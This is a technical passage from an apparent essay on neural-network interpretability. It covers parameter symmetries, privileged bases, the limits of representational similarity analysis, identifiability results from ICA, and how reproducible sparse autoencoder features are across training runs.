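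These may not be the only symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reviews what researchers have proved about this. Under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same thing differ only by swapped units and flipped signs. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. For example, a ReLU unit with weight 0 always outputs zero whether its added constant is 0 or −1, but no swap or rescaling turns one version into the other.

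### An invariance principle for claims about meaning

Parameter symmetries suggest a test for interpretations. If a claim about what a feature means is true of a network but becomes false after a transformation that preserves what the network computes, the claim describes the network's implementation, not its function.

Two networks related by a parameter symmetry give the same output for every input, so any claim about the function they compute is true of both or of neither. A claim that is true of only one must therefore depend on how that network computes the function.

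For the rescaled unit, the principle rules out the claim that an activation of 15 represents stronger evidence than an activation of 3, since both came from the same input to the same function. It allows the claim that the unit is active only for positive inputs, because that holds at every scale. In the linear example, it rules out the claim that the first unit carries all the information the next layer uses, because that is true only after the mixing.

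A claim about a feature direction can remain valid when the activations change, as long as the direction changes with them. If the activations h become gh, the direction φ must change equivariantly, to (g⁻¹)ᵀφ, which keeps the feature's strength φᵀh invariant.

A change of coordinates can alter the angles between activation vectors. For example, if g adds the second activation to the first, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. Many interpretability methods rely on angles and distances between activations, but in a linear stretch of a network, these depend on which of many equivalent coordinate systems training happened to produce.

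The principle can rule out claims, but it can't confirm them. For example, "this direction represents edges" and "this direction represents brightness" may both be unaffected by every parameter symmetry, even though at most one of them is right.

### Whether the implementation matters anyway

One reply is that people care about more than a network's current outputs. They also train networks further, want them to generalise well, and steer them by changing their activations. The original and rescaled units can be compared in each of these respects.

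| Operation, with input 1.5 | Output with weights 2 and 3 | Output with weights 10 and 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 9 | 9 |
| Set the activation to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Double the activation | 18 | 18 |
| Add 1 to the activation | 12 | 9.6 |
| One training step to lower the output | 8.71 | 6.74 |

The last row uses gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here the error is the output itself and the step size is 0.01. In the rescaled unit, a small change to the outgoing weight has a large effect, so the same training step lowers the output much further.

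Zhao and colleagues describe "teleportation" methods that use this difference by moving a network to an equivalent setting of its weights during training, which can speed up learning and improve how well the final network generalises. Path-SGD instead adjusts the training steps so that rescaling no longer affects training. Before any further training, two equivalent networks generalise identically because they give the same output for every input.

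The intervention rows show that some experiments are sensitive to scale. Adding 1 raises the first unit's activation by a third and the rescaled unit's by a fifteenth, so the two interventions aren't equivalent. Adding 5 to the rescaled unit gives 20 × 0.6 = 12, which matches the original. A researcher can therefore keep the principle by transforming the intervention along with the network.

The reply is right that implementation matters, but that doesn't refute the principle. It means that whether a transformation is harmless depends on what someone wants to predict. Someone about to train the network further should care about the scale of its activations, but that is no reason to think that an activation of 15 in one network represents something different from an activation of 3 in the other.

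### Why some architectures single out individual units

Whether a network's coordinates are arbitrary depends on its architecture. If they are, we have no reason to expect individual units to be more meaningful than random mixtures of units.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues worked out the symmetries that different activation functions allow. For each function σ, these are the invertible matrices A that have a matching matrix B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. If σ(x) = x, every invertible matrix qualifies. For the sigmoid, only matrices that reorder the coordinates of x qualify. For ReLU, the matrices can also rescale each coordinate by a positive factor.

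They then proved that the ReLU symmetries single out the units. Doubling the first unit's activation turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which points in a new direction, but turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), which points the same way. Varying the scaling factor sends any direction that combines several units to infinitely many others. So the only directions that belong to a finite set preserved by all the symmetries are those of individual units, with either sign.

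To test whether this affects interpretability, the team rotated the coordinates of three image classifiers and counted how many of the resulting axes matched a list of human concepts. In a standard ResNet-50, the number fell as the axes moved away from the units. It did not fall in a version without the final ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU at that point. However, these two networks had far fewer interpretable axes before rotation, so there were fewer for rotation to remove.

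A basis is privileged when the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. Transformers have some layers with a privileged basis and some without. Each block contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which applies a function to each of its neurons separately. A matrix then mixes the neurons' activations, and the result is added to the residual stream, a running total that later layers use as input. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits they found were about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons' activations than when they used the MLP's output after the mixing. They suggest this is because only the neuron basis is privileged.

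The residual stream has no function that acts on each coordinate separately, so in theory its axes should be arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reported that the axes are not arbitrary in practice. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. An essay on LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam could have this effect. Rotating a network's parameters, training it with plain gradient descent and then undoing the rotation gives the same result as training without the rotation, but with Adam the result is different.

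Randomly rotating a language model's axes modestly reduces how well single axes match linguistic properties and brain responses. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested 12 language models. They matched each target, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly one spot in a reader's brain responds to it, to the single best axis, and measured the correlation on new examples. Then they rotated the axes at random, which preserves every distance between activation vectors. The average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one brain-scanning experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and it fell for every model. An optimised rotation did better than the original axes on every target, often by a wide margin.

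This alignment was close to zero in untrained networks and developed mostly during training, with the most growth in the later stages. A claim about one coordinate of the residual stream is still a claim about the implementation, because rotating the stream and adjusting the layers around it would preserve the function. But the equivalent implementations are not equally likely to result from training, and the coordinates that do result are somewhat more informative than chance. A privileged unit can still be polysemantic.

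### Comparing networks by their similarities

Some methods avoid choosing axes by comparing only the relations between activation vectors. Representational similarity analysis, widely used in neuroscience, is the best known. A researcher presents the same inputs to two systems, such as a brain and a neural network. For each system, they compute a similarity for every pair of inputs, often the inner product of the two activation vectors, and arrange the results in a matrix. The correlation between the two matrices measures how alike the systems are, without anyone having to match neurons with units.

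Inner products don't change when the activations rotate, so the analysis misses the partial alignment with individual axes that de Varda and colleagues found. Rescaling individual units does change inner products. Suppose two ReLU units have activations (1, 1) for a cat, (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a car. The cat's inner product is 1 with both the dog and the car. If we multiply the first unit's activation by five and divide its outgoing weights by five, the network's outputs stay the same, but the cat becomes (5, 1) and the dog becomes (5, 0). Their inner product is now 25, while the cat's inner product with the car is still 1, so a researcher would conclude that the network groups cats with dogs.

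Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far this can go in networks with one hidden layer. They show that the known parameter symmetries, apart from reordering the units, change the activations in only three ways:

- **Scaling** multiplies a unit's activations by a constant, as in the cat example.
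- **Duplication** replaces a unit with several copies that share its outgoing weight. A unit with an outgoing weight of 3 could become two units with 1.5 each.
- **Addition** introduces new units whose effects on the output cancel, such as two identical units with outgoing weights of 4 and −4.

The similarity matrix M then splits into two sums:

M = Σᵢ γᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σⱼ δⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ

Each fᵢ lists one required feature's activations across all the inputs, and each uⱼ lists those of an added feature that the function doesn't need. In a ReLU network, symmetries can set the weights γᵢ and δⱼ to any positive values, so the unnecessary features can dominate the matrix.

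As the hidden layer gets wider, the range of possible correlations with any fixed reference matrix grows until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the inputs, the reference and the activation function, but not on what the network computes. When the images have more pixels than the test has images, the limiting range is typically −1 to 1. With 20 test images, 189 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough to get arbitrarily close to either extreme. A network could therefore be made to correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with a reference matrix from a brain without any change in its behaviour.

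A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) seems to conflict with this. Suppose the activations of two ReLU networks match up to a linear map and a constant at two neighbouring layers, and the task makes real use of every unit. Then the units in the earlier layer must match one to one, up to order and scale, because each ReLU unit creates a kink in the next layer's response at the point where it switches on, and a linear map cannot remove a kink.

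The two results are compatible, because the theorem concerns networks with no spare units and the freedom that Theiss and colleagues describe grows with the number of spare units. Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks leave few solutions. Theiss and colleagues reply that this need not hold if networks grow along with their tasks. Large language models perform hard tasks and have many parameters, so it is unclear which result describes them better.

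Theiss and colleagues also show how to remove the ambiguity by choosing, among all equivalent versions of a network, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the unit with weights 2 and 3, the sum is 4 + 9 = 13, and for the version with 10 and 0.6 it is 100.36. The minimum is 12, when both weights equal √6, or about 2.45. This rule fixes the scale of each unit and eliminates unnecessary units, which add to the sum without contributing to the function. Under some further conditions, it leaves a single similarity matrix, regardless of the network's width, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

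They call such geometries privileged. A claim about one of them can pass the invariance test, because every equivalent network leads to the same minimum. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks toward such a minimum, but the theorems describe exact minima in networks with a single hidden layer and do not show that a large trained model has reached one.

### When the inputs have symmetries

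Similarity matrices can also mislead when the symmetry is in the inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, start with four neurons that encode an angle. Their preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds to angles within 90 degrees of its preference. If the preferred angles are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each of those four angles activates only one neuron, and the similarity between any two of them is zero. If all the preferences shift by 45 degrees, each of the same four angles activates two neurons, and the similarity between neighbouring angles rises to 0.5.

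Both codes work equally well. In each, subtracting the activations of two opposite neurons gives the input's position along one axis, so a simple readout can recover the angle exactly. More generally, shifting a code doesn't change performance if every angle is equally common, the correct answer rotates along with the input, and rotating both the answer and the guess doesn't change the error. A shifted code with a correspondingly shifted readout then makes the same errors on shifted inputs.

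The similarity matrix stays the same for all inputs only if shifting the code acts as a rotation of the activation space. Some designers build this property into equivariant networks. The four neurons lack it because their ReLU cuts off part of each response.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The networks ended up with different offsets, and the further apart two networks' offsets were, the less similar their matrices looked (correlation −0.91). The offset had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the images.

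Using more neurons can weaken the effect. With the same broad responses, increasing the number of neurons from 4 to 40 reduces the largest change in similarity from 0.5 to about 0.004. But trained networks don't always use the extra neurons. In some runs, 15 neurons collapsed into four groups or all but four became inactive, and the large variation returned.

The offset does matter if the task treats some angles differently, for instance if upright images have a special meaning. So unless the researcher knows which symmetries the inputs and the task have, two different matrices are weak evidence that two networks compute different things.

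### Removing arbitrary coordinates

Knowing a task's symmetries can also make a network easier to interpret. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, studied small transformers that classify a new example from some labelled ones. Reordering the coordinates of every example or renaming the classes shouldn't affect the task, but the trained weights had little visible structure.

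The researchers trained new versions in which each layer works on randomly reordered coordinates and then restores the original order. Because the order changed on every pass, the layer had to perform the same computation in every coordinate. A fixed reordering would not have forced this, because the weights could have adapted to it. The new weights had a regular pattern, from which the researchers wrote down an explicit rule in which each layer moves an example's features and label according to those of similar examples.

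The two kinds of network behaved almost identically. Averaged over five training runs of each, the probabilities they gave to the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98 across 10,000 tasks. They also responded similarly to changes in the examples. This is good evidence that the original networks follow a similar rule, but it isn't proof, because networks with the same behaviour can work differently inside.

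## Can invariance recover one correct set of features from data alone?

The researchers who simplified those small transformers knew the task's symmetries in advance. Usually researchers don't, and have only a large collection of activation vectors. They hope that one way of dividing the vectors into features will stand out, as one labelling did for the dots at 0, 1 and 3. Statisticians have long studied a general version of this problem. They assume that hidden quantities, called factors, produced the data, and ask whether the data determine the factors.

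### Two Gaussian factors

Suppose two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Many pairs (s₁, s₂) form a round cloud, because their density depends only on the distance from the centre:

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

A 45° rotation moves the point (1, 1) to (√2, 0). But t₁² + t₂² always equals s₁² + s₂², so t₁ and t₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. The theory that s₁ and s₂ produced the data therefore predicts the same cloud of points as the theory that t₁ and t₂ did, and no amount of data can favour either. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the whole group of rotations, through any angle, is compatible with the data.

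*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a statistical model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Its example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ. It is 84% whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2, so no number of flips can reveal μ.

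The rotation problem comes from the round shape of the cloud. If each factor is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and the directions of the axes can be read from its edges. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, they pass through the corners. A point with the largest possible t₁, about 1.41, must have t₂ = 0, so t₁ and t₂ are not independent.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. Suppose the data are x = As, where A is an invertible matrix and the factors in s are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian. Then the data determine A up to the order and scale of the factors. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s. A mixture of independent quantities is generally closer to Gaussian than its ingredients, so one can look for the factors by searching for the least Gaussian directions. *Towards Interpretable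 Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) stresses that the result depends heavily on the assumption about the factors' shape and fails with just two Gaussian factors.

### Why independence is not enough when factors mix freely

Linear ICA assumes that the factors' effects add up. Lighting and position do not affect the pixels of a photograph this way, so it is natural to replace the matrix with an arbitrary smooth, invertible function, x = f(s). Darmois showed in 1952 that independence is then not enough to identify the factors.

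His construction works for any two measurements, such as height and weight. Each person's rank is the fraction of people of the same height who weigh less. At every height this rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height. Height and this rank are two independent factors that together determine both measurements. But weight and a person's height rank among people of the same weight work just as well. One could also start from some mixture of height and weight and build a matching independent factor. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives the version for any number of variables, in which each order of the variables produces a different solution.

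Looking for non-Gaussian factors no longer helps either. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out that stretching and squeezing a single factor can give it any distribution, including a Gaussian one. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published a general form of the negative result in 1999.

Machine-learning researchers nevertheless spent much of the 2010s designing networks that were supposed to find separate factors in unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem about this project. Let z consist of d > 1 independent factors, so that its density is p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, such that

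∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u

Under the derivative condition, changing any one factor in z changes every coordinate of f(z). Under the other condition, f(z) has the same distribution as z, so if z could have generated the data, f(z) could have too. Features that match z perfectly are completely mixed up relative to f(z), and a method that uses only the data cannot determine which was the source. Unlike the Gaussian rotation, this argument also applies to the square cloud.

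The team then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets and 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without the true labels. They left open that the task may be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method has to assume the right structure, and they argued that researchers should state these assumptions openly.

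### Pairs of inputs that share content

One assumption that helps is a known invariance. Image researchers often train networks without labels by making two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it or distorting its colours, and rewarding the network for representing both versions alike. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what this recovers. They divide the hidden factors into content c, which is identical in both versions, and style, which may change. Their theorems assume that:

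- the function from factors to inputs is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth;
- the factors have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere;
- every style factor has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and can move to any value near its current one;
- the researcher knows how many content factors there are.

The factors do not have to be independent. Under these conditions, a network g that represents both versions alike and loses no information recovers ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. If a coordinate of ĉ depended on style, the two versions in some pairs would differ in that coordinate, so g would not represent them alike.

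A network could also treat all pairs alike by giving the same output for everything. To rule this out, the training objective can reward outputs that are spread out, as measured by their entropy H:

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

Here x and x̃ are the two versions. Contrastive learning, a popular method that also pushes apart the representations of different pictures, approximates this objective. In simulations with five content and five style factors, the learned representation explained between 98% and 100% of the variation in content.

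The theorem recovers content only as a block. If the content is an object's shape and size, h can mix the two in any invertible way, so the ambiguity of the previous theorems remains within the block. The choice of alterations also determines what counts as content. When von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a network on small crops of rendered scenes, its representation captured the background's colour perfectly but predicted the object's class correctly only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven classes. A small crop can miss most of the object but usually keeps the background colour. Adding colour distortion raised the object score to 100% and cut the background score to 0.02 out of 1. People choose alterations that they believe preserve meaning, which the team says is arguably a weak form of supervision.

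Ordinary language-model training provides no such pairs. The theorem also assumes continuous factors and an invertible mapping, but different intentions can produce the same sentence. Researchers can still build pairs after training. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the changes are diverse enough, the method identifies the changing concepts up to order and scale, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

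### Several environments

Data from several environments can supply a different kind of constraint. Suppose both Gaussian factors have variance 1 in one environment, but s₁ has variance 4 in another. The rotated quantities t₁ and t₂ are independent in the first environment, but in the second their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are dependent. Only the original axes give independent factors in both environments.

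Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that this also works when the mixing is nonlinear. Assume that the log density of factor i in environment τ has the form

log p_τ(sᵢ) = bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ)

where only the number λ changes between environments. The log density of the observed data x then contains these terms plus one for how the mixing function stretches space. That last term is the hardest to handle, but it is the same in every environment. Subtracting the log density in environment 0 therefore removes it, along with every bᵢ:

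log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ (λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ)

Any two models that fit the data must agree on the left side for every environment. If there are more environments than factors, and the environments vary enough, the functions qᵢ(sᵢ) in one model must be a linear transformation of those in the other. If the factors are also independent overall, linear ICA can then recover them up to their order and a separate transformation of each. For example, if only the variances change, the method recovers each factor's square, which loses its sign.

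*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) uses any extra observed variable, such as time or a class label, in place of the environment, and requires that different factors never produce the same input. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) shows that when the distributions are sufficiently complex, no linear mixture remains to be resolved.

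Training text comes from known websites, languages and dates, which could serve as environments. But the theorems also require the factors to be independent within each source, and concepts such as "legal" and "formal" are not independent. They also require that different factors never produce the same input, and ambiguous sentences violate this requirement.

### What predicting the next word determines

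A language model's own training task gives a stronger guarantee about its final layer. Let f(x) be the final activation vector for a text x, and let g(y) be the vector the model has learned for a possible next token y, which is a word or part of one. The model's probability for y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Comparing y with some reference token y₀ cancels the sum:

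log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

So the predictions determine the inner product of f(x) with every difference g(y) − g(y₀). If two models make identical predictions for all texts, and their vectors point in enough independent directions, then a single invertible matrix A relates their final activations for every text, with f′(x) = A f(x). *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reviews the proof. Language models plausibly meet the condition about directions, since they have far more tokens than dimensions.

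Independently trained models do not meet the condition of identical predictions, since their predictions are at best close. The same work constructs two models whose predictions are very close but whose representations are highly dissimilar, related by a nonlinear transformation. The guarantee therefore does not automatically carry over to independently trained models.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to inner layers. It proves that, under certain conditions, the activations at any layer are nearly determined up to rigid transformations, which preserve distances. The conditions must rule out rescaling units in ways that change the distances between activations but not the function the network computes.

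A 45-degree rotation is both linear and rigid, so even where these theorems apply, they leave open the choice between the axes s₁, s₂ and t₁, t₂. They support looking for features as directions, because a linear transformation maps directions to directions, but they don't show which directions are the features.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) goes further by assuming that hidden concepts generate the text, and it connects the final-layer activations to those concepts. Its result requires conditions such as the concepts' probabilities changing only slowly with some possible next token, which nobody can check for concepts that have not been listed.

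### Sparse autoencoders and the freedom that remains

Sparse autoencoders try to choose among the remaining directions by assuming that only a few features are active at once. For an activation vector h, the encoder computes a list of coefficients z, and the decoder adds up directions in those proportions:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and together they form the dictionary, which usually contains many more directions than h has dimensions. Training minimises

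‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The function R penalises codes that are not sparse. In the original design, σ is ReLU and R is the sum of the coefficients, called an L1 penalty. The popular TopK design needs no penalty, because σ keeps only the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero.

Different dictionaries can fit equally well. Suppose the activations fill the quarter of a plane where both coordinates are positive. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct all of it, but so do (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, 1) is 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but also 5 × (0.8, −0.6) + 5 × (−0.6, 0.8). A TopK autoencoder that allows two active features can reconstruct the activations perfectly with either dictionary. An L1 penalty favors the first dictionary, whose coefficients for this vector add up to 2 instead of 10. A TopK autoencoder that allows only one active feature would also favor the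 first dictionary if most activations lay on the axes, as they would if the network's features usually appeared alone. So sparsity can single out one dictionary, but only for some combinations of data and objective.

Fixing the dictionary does not always fix the coefficients. If it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), then the vector (3, 4) is either 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries always allow a second encoder that is equally accurate but activates different features on some inputs. They therefore define identifiability for both parts. Two autoencoders with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′, trained independently on unlimited data, must satisfy

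‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

where Π is a matrix that can only reorder the features and flip their signs. The model is nearly identifiable if such bounds always hold.

They also prove that the bounds hold, and shrink as reconstruction improves, if the dictionary and the data meet certain conditions. Features that appear in the same input, or in any two observed inputs taken together, must point in nearly perpendicular directions. Every pair of features must sometimes occur apart, and the coefficients must vary enough.

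On artificial data with known features, separate training runs of a redesigned autoencoder agreed almost perfectly, with a 99.7% overlap in which features were active. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the overlap was only 38%, against 40% for standard TopK, although the redesigned autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs tested. Just allowing negative coefficients, so that one direction could represent both a feature and its opposite, raised the overlap to 63%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, meaning that training settles on different imperfect solutions.

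More data alone cannot supply the missing conditions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if they have the same objective, their average losses converge to the same values, training approaches the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same features apart from their order. More data helps the losses converge and may help training, but the theorem assumes the last condition, which is identifiability itself.

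In the team's experiments, good reconstruction did not guarantee reproducible features. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

### How much the features differ between runs

The most direct test is to train the same autoencoder again from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm paired each feature in one run with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing and both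 had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active. Its closest available match in another run responded to fragments of words.

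Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappeared across runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The comparison also included other autoencoder designs, such as JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

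| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 design is the most reproducible but reconstructs worst. More reproducible designs don't always reconstruct worse, since JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with about a third as many unstable features. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK design, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

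### What the unstable features have in common

Unstable features matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction, and to the model's next-word predictions, than removing a quarter as many stable features. Unstable features were also active on fewer tokens (0.18%, against 0.44% for stable ones) and responded more often to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

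They also occupy a smaller part of the activation space, which is much the same in every run. This suggests that the runs find the same region but end up with different axes within it, as with the two Gaussian factors. To test whether this could produce the pattern, the team generated artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding into a plane is therefore enough to cause instability, but it may not cause all of the instability in real models.

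Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features with many close neighbours are more likely to reappear across training runs, though they had expected the opposite. They measured each feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature from autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, this measure ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Six such statistics from a single run together reached 87%, which could spare researchers from doing many runs.

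Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature's second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. This suggests that features in crowded regions do not match similar directions in another run just by luck. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run represents with many features. Their measure counts only the ten nearest neighbours, while the GPT-2 analysis measures how many dimensions a whole group occupies, so both findings can be true.

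The number of features allowed to be active per token mattered more than any of this. With a limit of 64, 64% of the Pythia-70M features were stable. With a limit of 256, only 3% were stable, and most of the features were rarely or never active.

### Testing features against chance

Another test of whether a feature is real is whether its connection with something in the world could be a coincidence. Among thousands of features, some will correlate with a given property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested which of the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M help to classify 4,096 film-review sentences as positive or negative.

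The test creates a "knockoff" for each feature, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but was made without using the sentiment labels. A classifier then receives both. Feature j gets the score Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ and β̃ⱼ are the classifier's weights for the feature and its knockoff. A feature with no real connection to sentiment is as likely to score below zero as above, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false discoveries. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that on average at most 10% of the selected features would be false discoveries, and selected 129 of the 512.

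The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so the paper's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. A feature for sport or punctuation can be real without predicting sentiment. The 10% guarantee also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated their distribution with a Gaussian, although sparse features are zero much of the time.

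### Autoencoders with a known symmetry

Some scientific data have symmetries that researchers do know. If a network sees the same galaxy at four orientations, its activations will usually differ, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need four directions for one kind of galaxy. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, remove this redundancy. They train the autoencoder to give all rotated versions of an input the same coefficients, and separately learn a matrix M that turns the activations for an image into those for its rotated copy:

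ψ(g·x) ≈ M ψ(x)

Here ψ(x) denotes the network's activations and g is the rotation. In three image networks, such matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in the activations of transformed images, so treating the symmetry as linear was reasonable.

Erdogan and Lucic first tested equivariant autoencoders on artificial activations with known features in 16 dimensions. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations worse than ordinary ones, but they recovered the true features better when there were more features than dimensions. They think ordinary autoencoders reduce their reconstruction error by learning directions that match no true feature but help reconstruct many unrelated inputs.

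On images of simple shapes, they trained probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular shape was in a particular position. Among the autoencoders, the equivariant ones gave the most accurate probes on average for every network and both symmetry groups. Probes on the network's original activations were often more accurate, so the results are not evidence that the task requires autoencoders. They do show that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to which features are useful.

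This method needs a designer who knows the transformation group. That is easy for rotated images, but nobody has a comparable list of transformations for everything a language model represents.

### Why agreement between runs is not enough

If a network has one correct set of features and two runs find different sets, at least one run is wrong, and their reconstruction errors may not show which. Nelson and colleagues therefore call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering the true features. The requirement applies to the method as a whole rather than to each feature, because a feature found in only one run may be real and the other runs may have missed it. Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat each dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not necessarily the only one. On that view, disagreement between runs need not be an error, but we can't say that a feature from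 one dictionary is *the* feature the network uses.

Agreement across runs is also better evidence than a plausible description. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few features were stable across runs, yet the descriptions a language model wrote for the features could still score highly. Similarly, when Ghosh and colleagues trained on deliberately varied activations instead of a random sample, descriptions scored higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse.

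Some agreement between features comes from choices that the training runs shared. Lim and colleagues trained all their runs on the same data in the same order, and note that this probably makes features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection, so the similarity other researchers found between features in neighbouring layers probably depends on the shared seed.

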